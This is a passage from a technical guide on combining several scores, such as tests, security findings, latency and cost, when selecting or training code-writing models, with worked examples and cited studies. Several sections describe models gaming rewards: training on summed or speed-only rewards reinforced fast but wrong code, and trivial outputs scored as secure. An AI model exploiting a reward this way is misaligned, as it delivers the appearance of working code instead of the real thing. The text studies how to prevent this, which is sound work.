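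The remedy is to count security only for code that works. Zhao and colleagues do this in SusVibes because a solution that implements nothing meaningful can always be secure. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) applies the same condition to repairs, requiring a patch to block the exploit and preserve the program's original behavior. At deployment, a team can count a candidate's scan only if the candidate passes its functional tests.

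This condition matters even when nobody is trying to exploit the score. Zhao and colleagues asked an agent to list the likely security risks of each task before writing code. Across 186 tasks, the agent produced five more working, secure patches but 13 fewer working patches overall, a loss that a measure of security alone would have missed.

The share of working patches that are secure also depends on which tasks an agent completes. An agent that finishes only easy tasks may have a high share. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared models on the tasks that all of them had solved, where 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were secure, compared with 18.3% of Claude 4 Sonnet's. Over all 186 tasks, Claude still produced more patches that were both working and secure, because it completed far more tasks.

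## Combining the scores into one decision

In the search-endpoint example, dominance eliminated patch D and left A, B, C and E. Different rules pick different patches from these four, and each rule reflects a different judgment about how much each objective matters.

Most rules need the scores on a common scale. Here, the test score is the share of the 40 tests that the patch passes, speed is (200 − latency in ms)/140, and cheapness is 1.40 − cost in dollars. For both speed and cheapness, the best patch gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

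| Patch | Tests | Speed | Cheapness | 0.4 · tests + 0.4 · speed + 0.2 · cheapness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| C | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| D | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| E | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.63 |

### Weighted sums

The last column is a weighted sum. For a reward vector **v** with d objectives and weights w, the rule is

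u(**v**) = w_1 · v_1 + … + w_d · v_d.

A weighted sum trades objectives at fixed rates, so a large enough gain in one can offset a loss in any other. In this table, one failed test lowers the total by 0.01, as much as an extra 3.5 ms or five cents. C loses 0.02 for its two failed tests and still wins with 0.98. The weights imply that saving 3.5 ms is worth a failed test, a trade few engineers would knowingly make. For B to overtake C, tests would need about 81% of the total weight, with speed still weighted twice as heavily as cost.

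Giving correctness the larger weight may not be enough to rank correct outputs above wrong ones. Sijwali and Saha chose weights of 0.6 for function and 0.4 for security to give function slight priority, but under their formula a program with a wrong answer could still outscore a correct one.

The result also depends on how the engineer scales each score. Suppose a sixth run produces a patch that takes 1,000 ms, and the engineer rescales speed so that this patch gets 0 and C still gets 1. A's total becomes 0.85 and E's becomes 0.77, so A overtakes E because of a patch that nobody would deploy. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches*, a page for AlphaEvolve users, recommends dividing each measurement by the initial program's value. This also keeps the scale fixed when candidates are added or removed.

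Averaging two scores for the same objective doesn't necessarily make the result more accurate. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) compares security rewards for training a 7-billion-parameter model. The share of working, secure programs was 57.1% with a static analyzer, 54.5% with a learned scoring model, and 56.9% with the average of the two. A reward based on running the code reached 68.7%.

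An engineer who can't name weights may still know which of two patches is better. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* suggests showing an expert many pairs of outputs and fitting a logistic regression to the choices. With a weighted sum u, this means finding the weights that best fit

P(the expert prefers **a** to **b**) = 1 / (1 + exp(u(**b**) − u(**a**))).

The fitted rule still assumes that a given gain on one score always makes up for the same loss on another. If the expert would reject any patch that fails a test, whatever its other scores, a gate describes that preference better.

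### Gates

A gate followed by a ranking is the rule

u(**v**) = r(**v**) if every gated score meets its threshold, and −∞ otherwise,

where r is any rule for ranking the candidates that remain. The judgment here is that nothing can make up for missing the threshold. Exceeding it earns nothing either, unless r also counts that score.

Requiring all 40 tests to pass removes C. B then has the highest weighted sum, 0.87, but it has the security flaw. Also requiring no serious scanner findings removes B, and E wins with 0.63 over A's 0.56. Only the oracle shows that E is wrong. The three winners would be the same without the cheapness term.

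Changing the weights could make A win, but the engineer would have no reason to choose those weights without knowing about E's failure, so improving the tests would help more than adjusting the formula.

Gates also turn small measurement errors into rejections. Suppose the engineer adds a latency limit of 130 ms and each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 30 ms. E meets the limit with a true latency of 120 ms, but a gate that uses a single reading would reject it 37% of the time. The same errors would usually change a ranking much less. Repeating and calibrating the timings reduces this problem.

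### Products and priority orders

A product multiplies the scores instead of adding them:

u(**v**) = v_1^(w_1) · … · v_d^(w_d).

With equal weights, doubling any one score has the same effect on the total, and a zero on any objective makes the total zero. Among the three patches that pass both gates, A scores 1.00 × 0.14 × 0.50 = 0.07, while D and E score 0. A therefore has the highest score, and it has no known fault. But E scores 0 because its run cost the most, not because of its hidden failure. If the engineer had defined cheapness as 2.00 − dollars, E would have won by 0.34 to 0.16.

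Google Cloud advises against a related rule, dividing one score by another, because dividing by small numbers makes the result unstable. If the combined score is speed divided by cost, a run that costs one cent scores twice as high as an equally fast run that costs two cents.

A fixed priority order, or lexicographic rule, compares two candidates on the most important objective and moves to the next only if they tie. With the order tests, findings, latency, cost, the rule picks E. Any gain on a higher objective outweighs any loss on a lower one. If two patches tied on tests and findings, one that was 1 ms faster would win even if it cost $100 more. Two measured latencies are almost never exactly equal, so cost would almost never count. Rounding latencies to steps wider than the measurement error would create more ties for cost to break.

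A weighted sum can reproduce a priority order if the main score moves in whole steps and the other terms can't add up to a full step. Google Cloud gives the example of a program that plays matches:

score = matches won + w · (points scored / points possible), with w below 1.

One more win then outweighs any number of points. Similarly, an engineer could add 0.9 times speed to the *number* of tests passed. B would score 40.7 and C 38.9.

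### Leaving the choice to a person

The engineer can also keep the whole Pareto front and ask someone to choose from it. This still requires deciding which objectives to include, but nobody has to set the trade-offs between them before seeing the options.

That is useful because people find weights hard to state. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes problems at a food-delivery company, such as assigning couriers to orders, where managers express preferences in words but the software needs numbers. A language model translates a manager's request into weights, limits or priorities. A solver then finds a solution, and the manager reacts to it and asks for another. In simulations, the system needed fewer solutions than older interactive methods, but the quality of the final choice was less consistent. The model sometimes mistranslated a preference, so Ceyhan recommends letting users see and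 correct the numbers.

A front is easier to discuss as a list of the lowest price at each latency limit. Google Cloud's *Multi-objective optimization* suggests turning one objective into a limit, optimizing the other, and repeating this with different limits. Among the patches that pass both gates, A is the cheapest with a latency of at most 200 ms, and E is the cheapest with a latency of at most 150 ms. The manager can then decide whether saving 60 ms is worth another 50 cents per run.

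Pareto fronts become less useful as the number of objectives grows. If scores are independent and never tie, the chance that one of two random candidates dominates the other is 2^(1−d) for d objectives, which is 50% with two objectives, 12.5% with four and 0.2% with ten. With ten objectives, almost every candidate would be on the front unless the pool were very large. Google Cloud recommends using no more than three to five objectives.

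### Choices that no weights can make

Suppose three programs score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on security and speed. All three are on the Pareto front. The third is faster than the first and more secure than the second, so neither dominates it.

No weighted sum ranks the balanced program first. If security has weight w and speed has weight 1 − w, the three totals are w, 1 − w and 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so one of the extreme programs always scores highest. Points on the front that no weights can select are called unsupported. Trying every set of weights would not find the whole front.

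*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) shows that if all weights are positive, the winner of a weighted sum is always on the front. With a zero weight, it might not be. For example, if only tests count, D ties with A even though A dominates D. Suitable weights are guaranteed to exist for every point on the front only when the achievable scores have a convex shape. That condition fails here because the balanced program lies below the straight line between the two extremes. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) explains that if the whole front curves inward, weighted sums find only its endpoints.

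Other rules can select the balanced program. One rule picks the program with the highest product of the two scores, which is 0.16 for the balanced program and 0 for the other two. Maximizing the lower of the two scores also selects it, as does maximizing speed among programs with a security score of at least 0.3.

Whether this matters depends on how the team will use the result. If it can use the first program for half its jobs and the second for the other half, its average score is (0.5, 0.5), which beats the balanced program on both objectives. But alternating between an unusably slow search endpoint and an insecure one doesn't work for a team that needs a single endpoint to be reasonably fast and secure.

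In the search-endpoint example, all four patches on the front are supported, though some only by unusual weights. For example, patch A can win only if tests have more than ten times the weight of cheapness.

### Comparing the rules in training

Chambon and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B with several of these rules, using the same tests and the same ranking against human solutions. A program passed the speed check if it ranked in the top 30%. The graded rules used the rank itself.

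| Reward | Correct | Correct and in the faster half |
|---|---|---|
| One combined pass/fail for correctness and speed | 46.2% | 31.3% |
| Correctness gate, then pass/fail speed | 47.6% | 29.8% |
| Correctness gate, then graded speed from 0 to 1 | 47.6% | 24.3% |
| Correctness gate, then graded speed from 0.5 to 1 | 46.4% | 21.4% |
| Sum of pass/fail correctness and pass/fail speed | 35.8% | 25.4% |
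| Correctness and speed rewarded on separate tasks | 30.3% | 21.8% |
| Speed alone | 0% | 0% |

The sum cost about 10 points of correctness compared with the combined reward, far more than the roughly 2 points that could be due to chance. Writing out the rewards for each kind of program shows why:

| Program | Combined pass/fail | Gate, then pass/fail speed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and fast | 1 | 1 | 1 |
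| Correct and slow | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and fast | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong and slow | −1 | −1 | −1 |

When the scores are added, fast wrong code gets the same total as slow correct code. Suppose a model writes eight wrong programs for a hard problem, and four of them are fast. The fast ones get 0 and the slow ones get −1. The average is −0.5, so GRPO reinforces the fast ones, although none of them works. Wrong code can easily be fast, since a program that prints the same number for every input finishes almost immediately. When speed was the only reward, the model stopped producing correct programs.

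The sum does less harm when the model is already good at the task. With CWM, a 32-billion-parameter model, the sum gave 68.3% correct and 49.9% both correct and fast, compared with 70.2% and 50.4% for the combined reward. This is probably because the larger model writes fewer wrong programs for the sum to reward.

The combined reward gives slow correct code the same −1 as wrong code. This didn't measurably reduce correctness in this experiment. Correctness was 1.4 points lower than with the gated pass/fail reward, which is within the noise. A much stricter speed requirement could change this result, because few programs would earn more than −1.

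The graded time scores did worse than pass/fail, even with a correctness gate. Chambon and colleagues attribute this partly to timing noise, which a graded score passes on to the model. Rounding the score to ten steps raised the correct-and-fast rate from 24.3% to 25.4% or 27.5%, depending on the ranking formula. Only the gain to 27.5% is clearly more than chance.

The size of the reward probably matters too. With the combined reward, a correct program that moves into the top 30% gains 2 points. With graded speed from 0 to 1, moving from the 50th percentile to the 30th gains only 0.2, while becoming correct gains at least 1. Halving the graded range reduced the incentive further, and the result fell to 21.4%, close to the 20.6% that the same tests gave without any time pressure. (Their version of GRPO doesn't rescale rewards by their spread, so a smaller difference does produce a weaker push.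 The later section on training covers such rescaling.)

In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write GPU kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. They also found that a stepped reward worked better than rewarding correct kernels by their raw speedup. Their stepped reward was −1 for a wrong kernel, 1 for a correct one, 2 if it was also more than 5% faster than PyTorch's ordinary version, and 3 if it also beat PyTorch's compiler by the same margin.

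| Reward | Correct | Correct and faster than the compiler | Typical speedup over the compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 98.8% | 96.8% | 2.11× |
| Raw speedup | 96.8% | 60.4% | 1.25× |

The third column favors the steps because the top step rewards beating the compiler. But the steps also produced a larger typical speedup, which is closer to what the other reward targeted. Dai and colleagues explain that raw speedups contain outliers and favor kernels that are easy to accelerate.

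### Partial credit for wrong programs

InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve's users write their own scoring functions and run them on their own machines. Google Cloud gives these users two pieces of advice that seem to conflict. Its guide to evaluators favors partial credit and recommends soft penalties, even for hard requirements, based on how close a candidate comes to meeting them. *Quantify the optimization target* recommends keeping correctness out of the reward and enforcing it as a hard gate, which it calls the main defense against an agent that games the metric.

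Partial credit is most useful when few candidates pass. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains a correct one only about 8% of the time. In the other 92% of groups, a pass/fail reward gives every attempt the same score, so those groups contribute nothing to the GRPO update. At a 50% success rate, fewer than 1% of groups receive identical scores.

It is also safer in search than in training. A search can build on patch C while a gate keeps C itself from being deployed, but giving C credit in training makes the model more likely to write similar patches.

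GPU kernels are a case where success is rare at first, and developers have chosen differently. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) gives 0.4 to a kernel that compiles, another 1.0 if its output is correct, and up to 1.5 more for speed. For a speedup s of at least 1, the speed term is

min(0.375 · (log₂ s)², 1.5),

so it reaches its limit at a fourfold speedup, and a mistaken reading of 100× earns no more than 4×. *MusaCoder* (2026) reserves positive rewards and speed bonuses for fully correct kernels, and treats implausibly large speedups as failures.

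Partial credit and a gate can work together if failed programs get credit for progress toward correctness, never for speed, and always score below the worst correct program. Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, use such a scale:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| No program in the answer | −0.05 |
| Program doesn't compile | 0.00 |
| Program crashes | 0.05 |
| Program runs but gives a wrong answer | 0.10 |
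| Correct program | 0.15 or more, depending on speed |

Training on this reward raised a model's share of correct programs from 11.1% to 54.6%. Without the credit for failed programs, the share was 39.5%, but that doesn't show that partial credit caused the difference. A plain pass/fail reward for correctness, which also gives failed programs no credit, reached 50.0%, and removing either of two small speed bonuses from the full reward lowered the share to about 40%. Jing and colleagues trained every version with the same random seed and acknowledge that the comparison can't establish that any one part is necessary.

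Their results also show that a graded time score can help. A correct program got most of its reward for the share of the gap it closed between a slow baseline's running time and that of an expert's solution. With the full reward, 46.4% of tasks got a correct program faster than the baseline, compared with 31.7% when only correctness counted. They didn't test a pass/fail speed score on its own, so this doesn't contradict Chambon and colleagues. The graded score needs an expert's running time for each training task, which a company may not have.

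A soft penalty can protect correctness as well as a gate does, but only if it is large enough. If the engineer drops the test term from the weighted sum and instead subtracts 0.05 for each failed test, C still beats B, by 0.50 to 0.47. Speed and cheapness together can add at most 0.6, so a penalty of more than 0.6 per failed test guarantees that no failing patch outranks a passing one. A candidate can miss a latency limit by a fraction of a millisecond, so a latency penalty also needs a fixed part that applies to every miss.

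Google Cloud's two pieces of advice therefore suit different stages. Soft penalties help a search find a correct program, and a hard gate should determine which program the search returns.

### The price of many gates

Every gate rejects some good candidates. If a good candidate passes gate i with probability t_i and the gates make their mistakes independently, it passes all of them with probability

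t_1 · t_2 · … · t_k.

If four gates each reject 5% of good candidates and their errors are independent, 81% (0.95⁴) of good candidates pass all four. With ten such gates, 60% pass. The loss is smaller if the gates tend to reject the same good candidates, and only 5% if they all reject exactly the same ones.

In search, the harm from wrongly rejecting good candidates depends on how many the agent produces. If it produces one, four independent gates reject it 19% of the time, leaving the engineer with nothing to deploy. If it produces three, the gates reject all of them only 0.6% of the time, provided their errors are also independent across candidates. Extra candidates don't help in this way during training, because a combined pass/fail reward would still penalize about 19% of good programs as if they were wrong.

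A team can reduce this loss by using gates only for failures it would never accept. If the engineer has gates for tests, scanner findings, latency and cost, but would tolerate a somewhat slower or more expensive patch, latency and cost belong in the ranking instead. The two remaining gates would keep 90% of good candidates.

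## Searching for better outputs with several scores

The rules in the previous section choose from a finished pool of candidates. A search can also use scores to decide which candidates to produce next. Best-of-N generates candidates independently. Tree search builds a candidate step by step and returns to the steps that led to good results. Evolutionary search rewrites complete candidates and keeps the best ones to rewrite again.

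The reward vector can enter these procedures at five points.

| Point in the search | Best-of-N | Tree search | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection of what to extend | Not used | Weighted results of each branch, plus a bonus for branches with few visits | Parents come from an archive of non-dominated candidates |
| Expansion | Not used | A predictor may score unfinished candidates | Target scores may go into the model's prompt |
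| Feedback | Not used | Results update every step that led to them | The model reads past scores and failed checks |
| Stopping | After N candidates, or at the first to pass | When new results stop extending the front | When nothing has entered the archive for several rounds |
| Final choice | Gates, then a ranking | Best stored result for the given weights | Gates, then a rule or a person |

### Best-of-N with filters

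Using the gates and weighted sum to pick patch E was best-of-N with five candidates. If no candidate passes the gates, the procedure returns nothing.

The runs can all happen in parallel, but none uses another's scores, so a sixth run is as likely to repeat patch C's mistakes as the first was. The verifier's false positives also cap accuracy, however many candidates are generated.

The ranking can be a count of approvals. Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025), in *Multi-Agent Verification*, introduced a method called BoN-MAV, in which several language-model judges each answer True or False about one aspect of a candidate, such as its logic or its units. The candidate with the most approvals wins. They wrote 20 judges using two inexpensive models and tested the method on eight models' answers. Four of those models gave these results on 300 competition mathematics problems, with 16 answers per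 problem:

| Model that wrote the answers | Single answer | Most common answer | Trained scoring model's choice | Most approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 52.7% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 66.0% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 64.7% | 70.3% | 71.0% | 72.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.0% | 74.7% | 72.3% | 73.0% |
| GPT-4o | 68.3% | 77.3% | 80.7% | 76.3% |

Choosing by approvals always beat a single answer here, but it did not always beat the other ways of choosing. With 300 problems, differences of two or three points could be due to chance. The models are also old, so the results are weak evidence of how much current models would gain.

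BoN-MAV needs no labels at deployment, though Lifshitz and colleagues used labelled questions to choose which judges to keep for each subject. On the two benchmarks where they also tested all 20 judges, skipping this selection lowered scores by 0 to 4 points. The larger drawback is the number of judge calls, since ten judges and 16 candidates require 160 per question. The other methods did better with a small budget, but with 256 answers per problem from Gemini-1.5-Flash, BoN-MAV reached 69%, while the other two methods leveled off at about 61%.

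Counting approvals is a weighted sum with equal weights. In one example, a judge that checked unit conversions approved a wrong solution because the problem had no units to convert, and its vote counted as much as any other. Equal weighting does little harm when most judges check for the same kind of error. If the judges cover different objectives, approvals for style and speed could outweigh a rejection from the only judge that detected a security flaw, so the security judge should be a gate that rejects any output it fails.

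### Running cheap checks first

Checks vary widely in cost. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of tools that detect bad citations, reports that language-model checks cost about a hundred times as much as rule-based ones. In *Sherlock* (2025), a single verifier multiplied the cost of producing an output by up to 53.

A candidate that fails one gate doesn't need the others, so the order of the gates affects the bill. Let check i cost c_i and pass a share p_i of candidates. If the checks' results are independent, the expected cost per candidate is

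c_1 + p_1 · c_2 + p_1 · p_2 · c_3 + …

Paranjape, Mandal and Sun (2026), in *Optimality of Sequential Filtering Under Independent Cost and Selectivity Models*, prove that this is lowest when the checks run in increasing order of

c_i / (1 − p_i),

which is the average cost of each rejection. The proof compares two neighbouring checks. Running A before B costs c_A + p_A · c_B, and the reverse order costs c_B + p_B · c_A. The first is cheaper exactly when A has the lower ratio, so swapping any pair that is out of order saves money. The rule itself is older. *Max-Throughput for (Conservative) k-of-n Testing* (2011) already describes it and notes that it appears under several names, including "pipelined filter ordering".

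Here are four fictional gates for the search endpoint:

| Gate | Cost per candidate | Share that passes | Cost per rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | $0.04 | 50% | $0.08 |
| Security scanner | $0.01 | 95% | $0.20 |
| Investigation by an agent | $1.00 | 40% | $1.67 |
| Timing on an isolated machine | $0.30 | 90% | $3.00 |

Running every check on every candidate costs $1.35 per candidate. Running the cheapest checks first and stopping at the first failure costs $0.62. The order in the table lowers this to $0.58 by running the agent's investigation before the timing, because the investigation rejects so many candidates. Most of the saving comes from stopping early and leaving the expensive checks until late, so a rough order is usually good enough.

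The order doesn't change which candidates pass all the gates, but dependence between checks can change which order is cheapest. Suppose the investigation mostly rejects patches that also fail the tests, and accepts 80% of the patches that pass the tests. Its cost per rejection is then $5, so the timing should come before the investigation. An engineer should therefore measure each check's pass rate on candidates that passed the earlier checks. *Ordering Selection Operators Using the Minmax Regret Rule* (2015) notes that the ordering problem is solved only when costs and pass rates are known exactly. In a search, pass rates also change as the candidates improve.

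If the engineer can rank the surviving patches with measurements already taken, they can save more work by running the resource-intensive gate in ranked order and stopping at the first patch that passes. This selects the same patch as running the gate on all of them. With ten survivors and a 40% pass rate, it takes about 2.5 investigations on average instead of ten.

A small version of a long evaluation can also screen out weak candidates early. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) describes an evolutionary search for judge prompts. A full evaluation ran a prompt five times on each of 15 recorded agent runs, for a total of 75 judge runs. The search first ran each new prompt twice on one recording and continued only with those that scored above 0.01. Such a low threshold removes broken prompts without discarding many useful ones.

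### One step of tree search

In tree search, each node is an unfinished candidate and each branch is a possible next step. Monte Carlo tree search repeatedly follows promising branches down the tree, adds a new node, evaluates what it reaches, and updates every node on the path with the result.

Suppose the agent has two ways to start speeding up the search endpoint. Child 1 makes small edits to the database query, which rarely break anything but save little time. Child 2 adds a cache, which saves more time but breaks more tests. The search has made N = 20 visits and recorded the average score for tests and speed, each from 0 to 1. The weights are 0.8 for tests and 0.2 for speed, and the search next visits the child with the highest value of

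weighted mean + 0.5 · √(ln N / n),

where n is the number of visits to that child.

| | Child 1 | Child 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits (n) | 15 | 5 |
| Mean scores for tests and speed | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Weighted mean | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Bonus | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Total | 0.98 | 1.03 |

The search visits child 2 despite its lower weighted mean, because an average over five visits might be too low. If its mean is unchanged after two more visits, child 2's total falls to 0.97 and child 1's rises to 0.99, so the search returns to child 1.

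The ranking also depends on the weights. If tests had more than about 85% of the weight, child 1 would already be ahead. Each child stores its scores separately, so the search can recompute the totals for any weights without rerunning anything.

An average can hide the available trade-offs, however. If half of a child node's completions score (1, 0) and the other half score (0, 1), the mean is (0.5, 0.5), which no completion achieves. *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree-Search* (Painter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) instead gives each node a set of the best achievable vectors. The paper is about planning in uncertain environments, not language models.

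### One search for many preferences

Lu, Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *MoFlow*, apply this method to agent workflows, which are fixed arrangements of model calls and tools. A workflow may ask a model for one answer, or for several answers followed by a vote. MoFlow scores each workflow on five objectives:

- **Accuracy** is the share of problems it solves.
- **Cost** is the number of tokens per problem.
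- **Latency** is the number of model calls that have to run one after another.
- **Consistency** is 1 minus four times the variance of accuracy over three repeated runs.
- **Robustness** uses the same formula over three paraphrases of the problem.

A workflow that always fails has no variance, so it gets perfect scores for consistency and robustness. These scores have the same weakness as a security score that gives an empty file a high score.

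Each trial of the search goes as follows:

1. The search draws random weights for the five objectives.
2. Starting from an empty workflow, a language model proposes up to four next steps. The search picks one with a rule like the one above, except that it keeps separate estimates for different regions of the weights.
3. The model turns the chosen step into a concrete one, with up to three versions over repeated visits. This continues until the workflow is complete or the search reaches a new node.
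4. The search runs a complete workflow on 10 or 20 problems, six times each. It can't run an unfinished one, so a small neural network predicts accuracy, consistency and robustness. If the network is too uncertain, the search completes the workflow in a few ways and runs those.
5. Every node on the path adds the new score vectors to its set and drops any that are dominated.

The search runs 40 trials, then continues until ten more trials raise the hypervolume by less than 1%. Hypervolume measures how much of the score space a set of candidates dominates, starting from a fixed worst point. For example, with (0, 0) as the worst point, the score vectors (0.9, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.8) dominate rectangles with areas of 0.18 and 0.48. These overlap by 0.12, so the hypervolume is 0.54. A workflow that always fails has zero accuracy, so it adds no volume.

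When a user later supplies weights, MoFlow follows the stored sets from the root, taking the best step for those weights at each node without any model calls.

Lu and colleagues tested eleven sets of weights. Five put all the weight on one objective, five put 60% on one and 10% on each of the others, and one weighted all five equally. They reran each of six other workflow generators for every set of weights, so each baseline optimized exactly what the test measured. A single MoFlow search produced all eleven workflows without using the weights in advance. The table shows the hypervolume on new problems, with GPT-5 Mini as the model. The offline version uses a network trained on earlier searches and runs no workflows during its own search.

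| Benchmark | Best baseline | MoFlow | MoFlow, offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 29.85 (AFlow) | 31.39 | 33.02 |
| MATH-Hard (mathematics) | 21.87 (AFlow) | 21.69 | 21.85 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 27.71 (AFlow) | 34.92 | 35.14 |
| SWE-Bench Lite (bug fixing) | 7.30 (EvoMAS) | 7.54 | 6.89 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 20.17 (ADAS) | 18.42 | 20.39 |
| HotpotQA-Hard (multi-step questions) | 30.35 (EvoMAS) | 30.14 | 29.27 |
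| Highest average of any baseline, and MoFlow's averages | 21.66 (ADAS) | 24.02 | 24.43 |

On average, MoFlow beat the best baseline by 10.9%, and its offline version beat the same baseline by 12.8%. Much of this comes from MBPP; without that benchmark, the best baseline is EvoMAS, and the leads shrink to 1.8% and 3.9%. Each benchmark had only 20 or 50 test problems, and Lu and colleagues list a single random seed, so leads that small could be noise. On AIME with three other models, MoFlow came second each time, behind a different baseline for each model. There is stronger evidence that one search roughly matched eleven dedicated searches.

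Whether that saves money depends on how many trade-offs a team needs. A MoFlow search used 116 to 597 million tokens, while a baseline used 5.6 to 28.7 million for each set of weights. The totals are comparable for eleven sets of weights, but a team that already knows which trade-off it wants would spend less on a baseline. The offline search used about 3 million tokens, but its network learned from six earlier searches on the same benchmarks, which together used 1.3 billion.

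MoFlow's accuracy score uses answer labels during the search. Lu and colleagues grade workflows with stored answers, reference tests and SWE-Bench's official tests. Consistency and robustness are calculated from accuracy, so they need the labels too. An unlabelled task could be scored only on tokens and call counts. Using an oracle this way during design is legitimate because the reported results come from separate problems. But a company can't repeat the search on its own tasks until it has answers for some of them or replaces the three scores that need labels.

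Lu and colleagues also tried building a separate tree for each question. That version graded workflows on the same question they were meant to answer, so it couldn't run at deployment as tested. It produced more expensive workflows without improving the other objectives.

MoFlow accepts only weighted sums, so a user can't ask for the unsupported trade-offs described in the previous section. The team also has to supply a list of possible steps for each kind of task.

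Other tree searches use labels more simply. *HARNESSFLOW* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches over the complete software around a model and chooses designs by one score, the success rate on tasks with known answers. The score doesn't include cost, so the search doesn't favor the cheaper of two equally accurate designs.

### Predicting the scores before running anything

Searching for better outputs on each new question is practical if the search predicts scores instead of measuring them. *Dynamic Harness Search* (Sagar, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SHIFT that does this to design a harness (the agents, their instructions and their tools) for each question. The search starts with one agent that has no tools and makes up to ten changes, such as adding a planner or allowing web search. A small model suggests changes and predicts how well each design would do. After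 64 rounds of tree search, which take less than a second on one graphics processor, SHIFT runs only the chosen design.

The small model learns from designs that were run on labelled training questions. Its target starts from

R = 1.5u − 0.5 − penalties,

where u is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The penalties cover tokens, latency, timeouts, the number of agents and the kinds of tools, and they add up to at most 0.58. Sagar and colleagues limit R to the range from −1 to 1 and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. A correct result then scores at least 0.71 and a wrong one at most 0.25, so no saving can make up for a wrong answer. SHIFT therefore needs labels for training but none to design a harness for a new question.

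The paper compares SHIFT with 17 baselines on six benchmarks. The search can run either the design it visited most or the one with the highest predicted reward. The last two rows are results for the same trained model without tree search.

| Method | Mean accuracy | OfficeQA | GAIA | Tokens, relative to a direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace, the best baseline | 72.7% | 29.3% | 53.6% | 40.8× |
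| SHIFT, most-visited design | 79.9% | 59.3% | 68.6% | 84.3× |
| SHIFT, highest predicted reward | 74.5% | 39.0% | 64.7% | 27.7× |
| Always make the likeliest change | 79.8% | 52.8% | 75.2% | 120.2× |
| Always make the change with the highest predicted reward | 60.2% | 10.6% | 34.0% | 5.3× |

SHIFT's gains over Trace are on OfficeQA, which has questions about long documents, and GAIA, which has general assistant tasks. OfficeQA had only 41 test questions, but SHIFT's most-visited design did better than Trace on 24 of them and worse on four, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain. On the spreadsheet benchmark, SHIFT scored 87.8%, while another baseline scored 95.3%.

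Tree search mainly reduced token use. Making the most likely change each time was about as accurate, probably because the small model had learned its suggestions from earlier tree searches, but it used more tokens. Following the predicted reward one change at a time used few tokens but was much less accurate. Adding an agent may look wasteful until a later change gives it a useful tool, so a search that looks only one step ahead rejects the addition.

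The predictor also has to be trained before it can be used. Sagar and colleagues trained a separate one for each benchmark, using between 1,092 and about 9,400 runs. This took as many tokens as answering between 440 and 6,200 test questions. Because the predictor estimates a single reward, a team that changes the weights has to retrain it. MoFlow, by contrast, lets a team change the weights without retraining, but it uses the same workflow for every question of a given type.

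### Keeping an archive of good candidates

Evolutionary search works with complete candidates, so it can measure each one directly. *ESCROW* (2026) gives a clear version of the procedure for an agent's skill sets, scored on pass rate and cost:

1. A model modifies an existing candidate.
2. The new candidate has to pass a gate.
3. It enters the archive only if no member dominates it. Any members that it dominates leave.
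4. The archive has a fixed maximum size.
5. The search stops after a set number of rounds without a new entry.

The operators then choose from the archive, perhaps an expensive skill set for high-value cases and a cheap one for bulk work.

Suppose the five patches arrive in the order D, A, C, B, E. D enters the archive first, and A then replaces it. If the gates require that all tests pass and that there are no serious findings, C and B never enter, so the final archive contains A and E. Without the gates it contains A, B, C and E, so the next round could build on C.

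Developers differ on whether to keep partly correct candidates during a search. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) reports that when Google's AlphaEvolve optimized encryption code, only top-ranked correct programs returned to its database. *COEVO* (2026), which evolves chip designs, treats the degree of correctness as another objective, so a partly correct design can stay in the search. As with partial credit, the final output should still have to pass a correctness gate.

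The scores can also go into the model's prompt. In *Evolving Loop Programs* (2026), the model receives the measured scores, the current Pareto front and a target vector. At the end it recommends a fast program, a high-quality one and a compromise. When the search is for quality alone, its operators leave latency out of the ranking and the feedback.

None of these searches needs labels if the scores can be computed at deployment. *HarnessPro* (2026) evolves agent software without reference solutions or official tests. It scores each candidate on its pass rate on generated tests and its running cost. In each round, it drops candidates that fall below a minimum pass rate or are dominated by others, then keeps some that are cheap, some that perform well and some that balance the two. Errors in the generated tests therefore affect every later round as well as the final choice.

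An archive also tends to keep patches that got lucky measurements. If 20 patches are equally fast and each gets one reading with a random error of 30 ms, the lowest reading will be about 56 ms too low on average. The patch with that reading may push better ones out of the archive and stay there for the rest of the search. Remeasuring members before they become parents, and again before the final choice, reduces the problem.

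### Searching with violated constraints

A score shows how bad a candidate is, but a list of violated requirements also shows what to fix. *VERAS* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such lists to guide a coding agent through planning and scheduling problems. One task is to schedule 36 operations in a hospital with a single robotic scope. An ordinary agent wrote a program that let two rooms use the scope at once. The agent's own checks also omitted the one-scope limit, so they passed the schedule.

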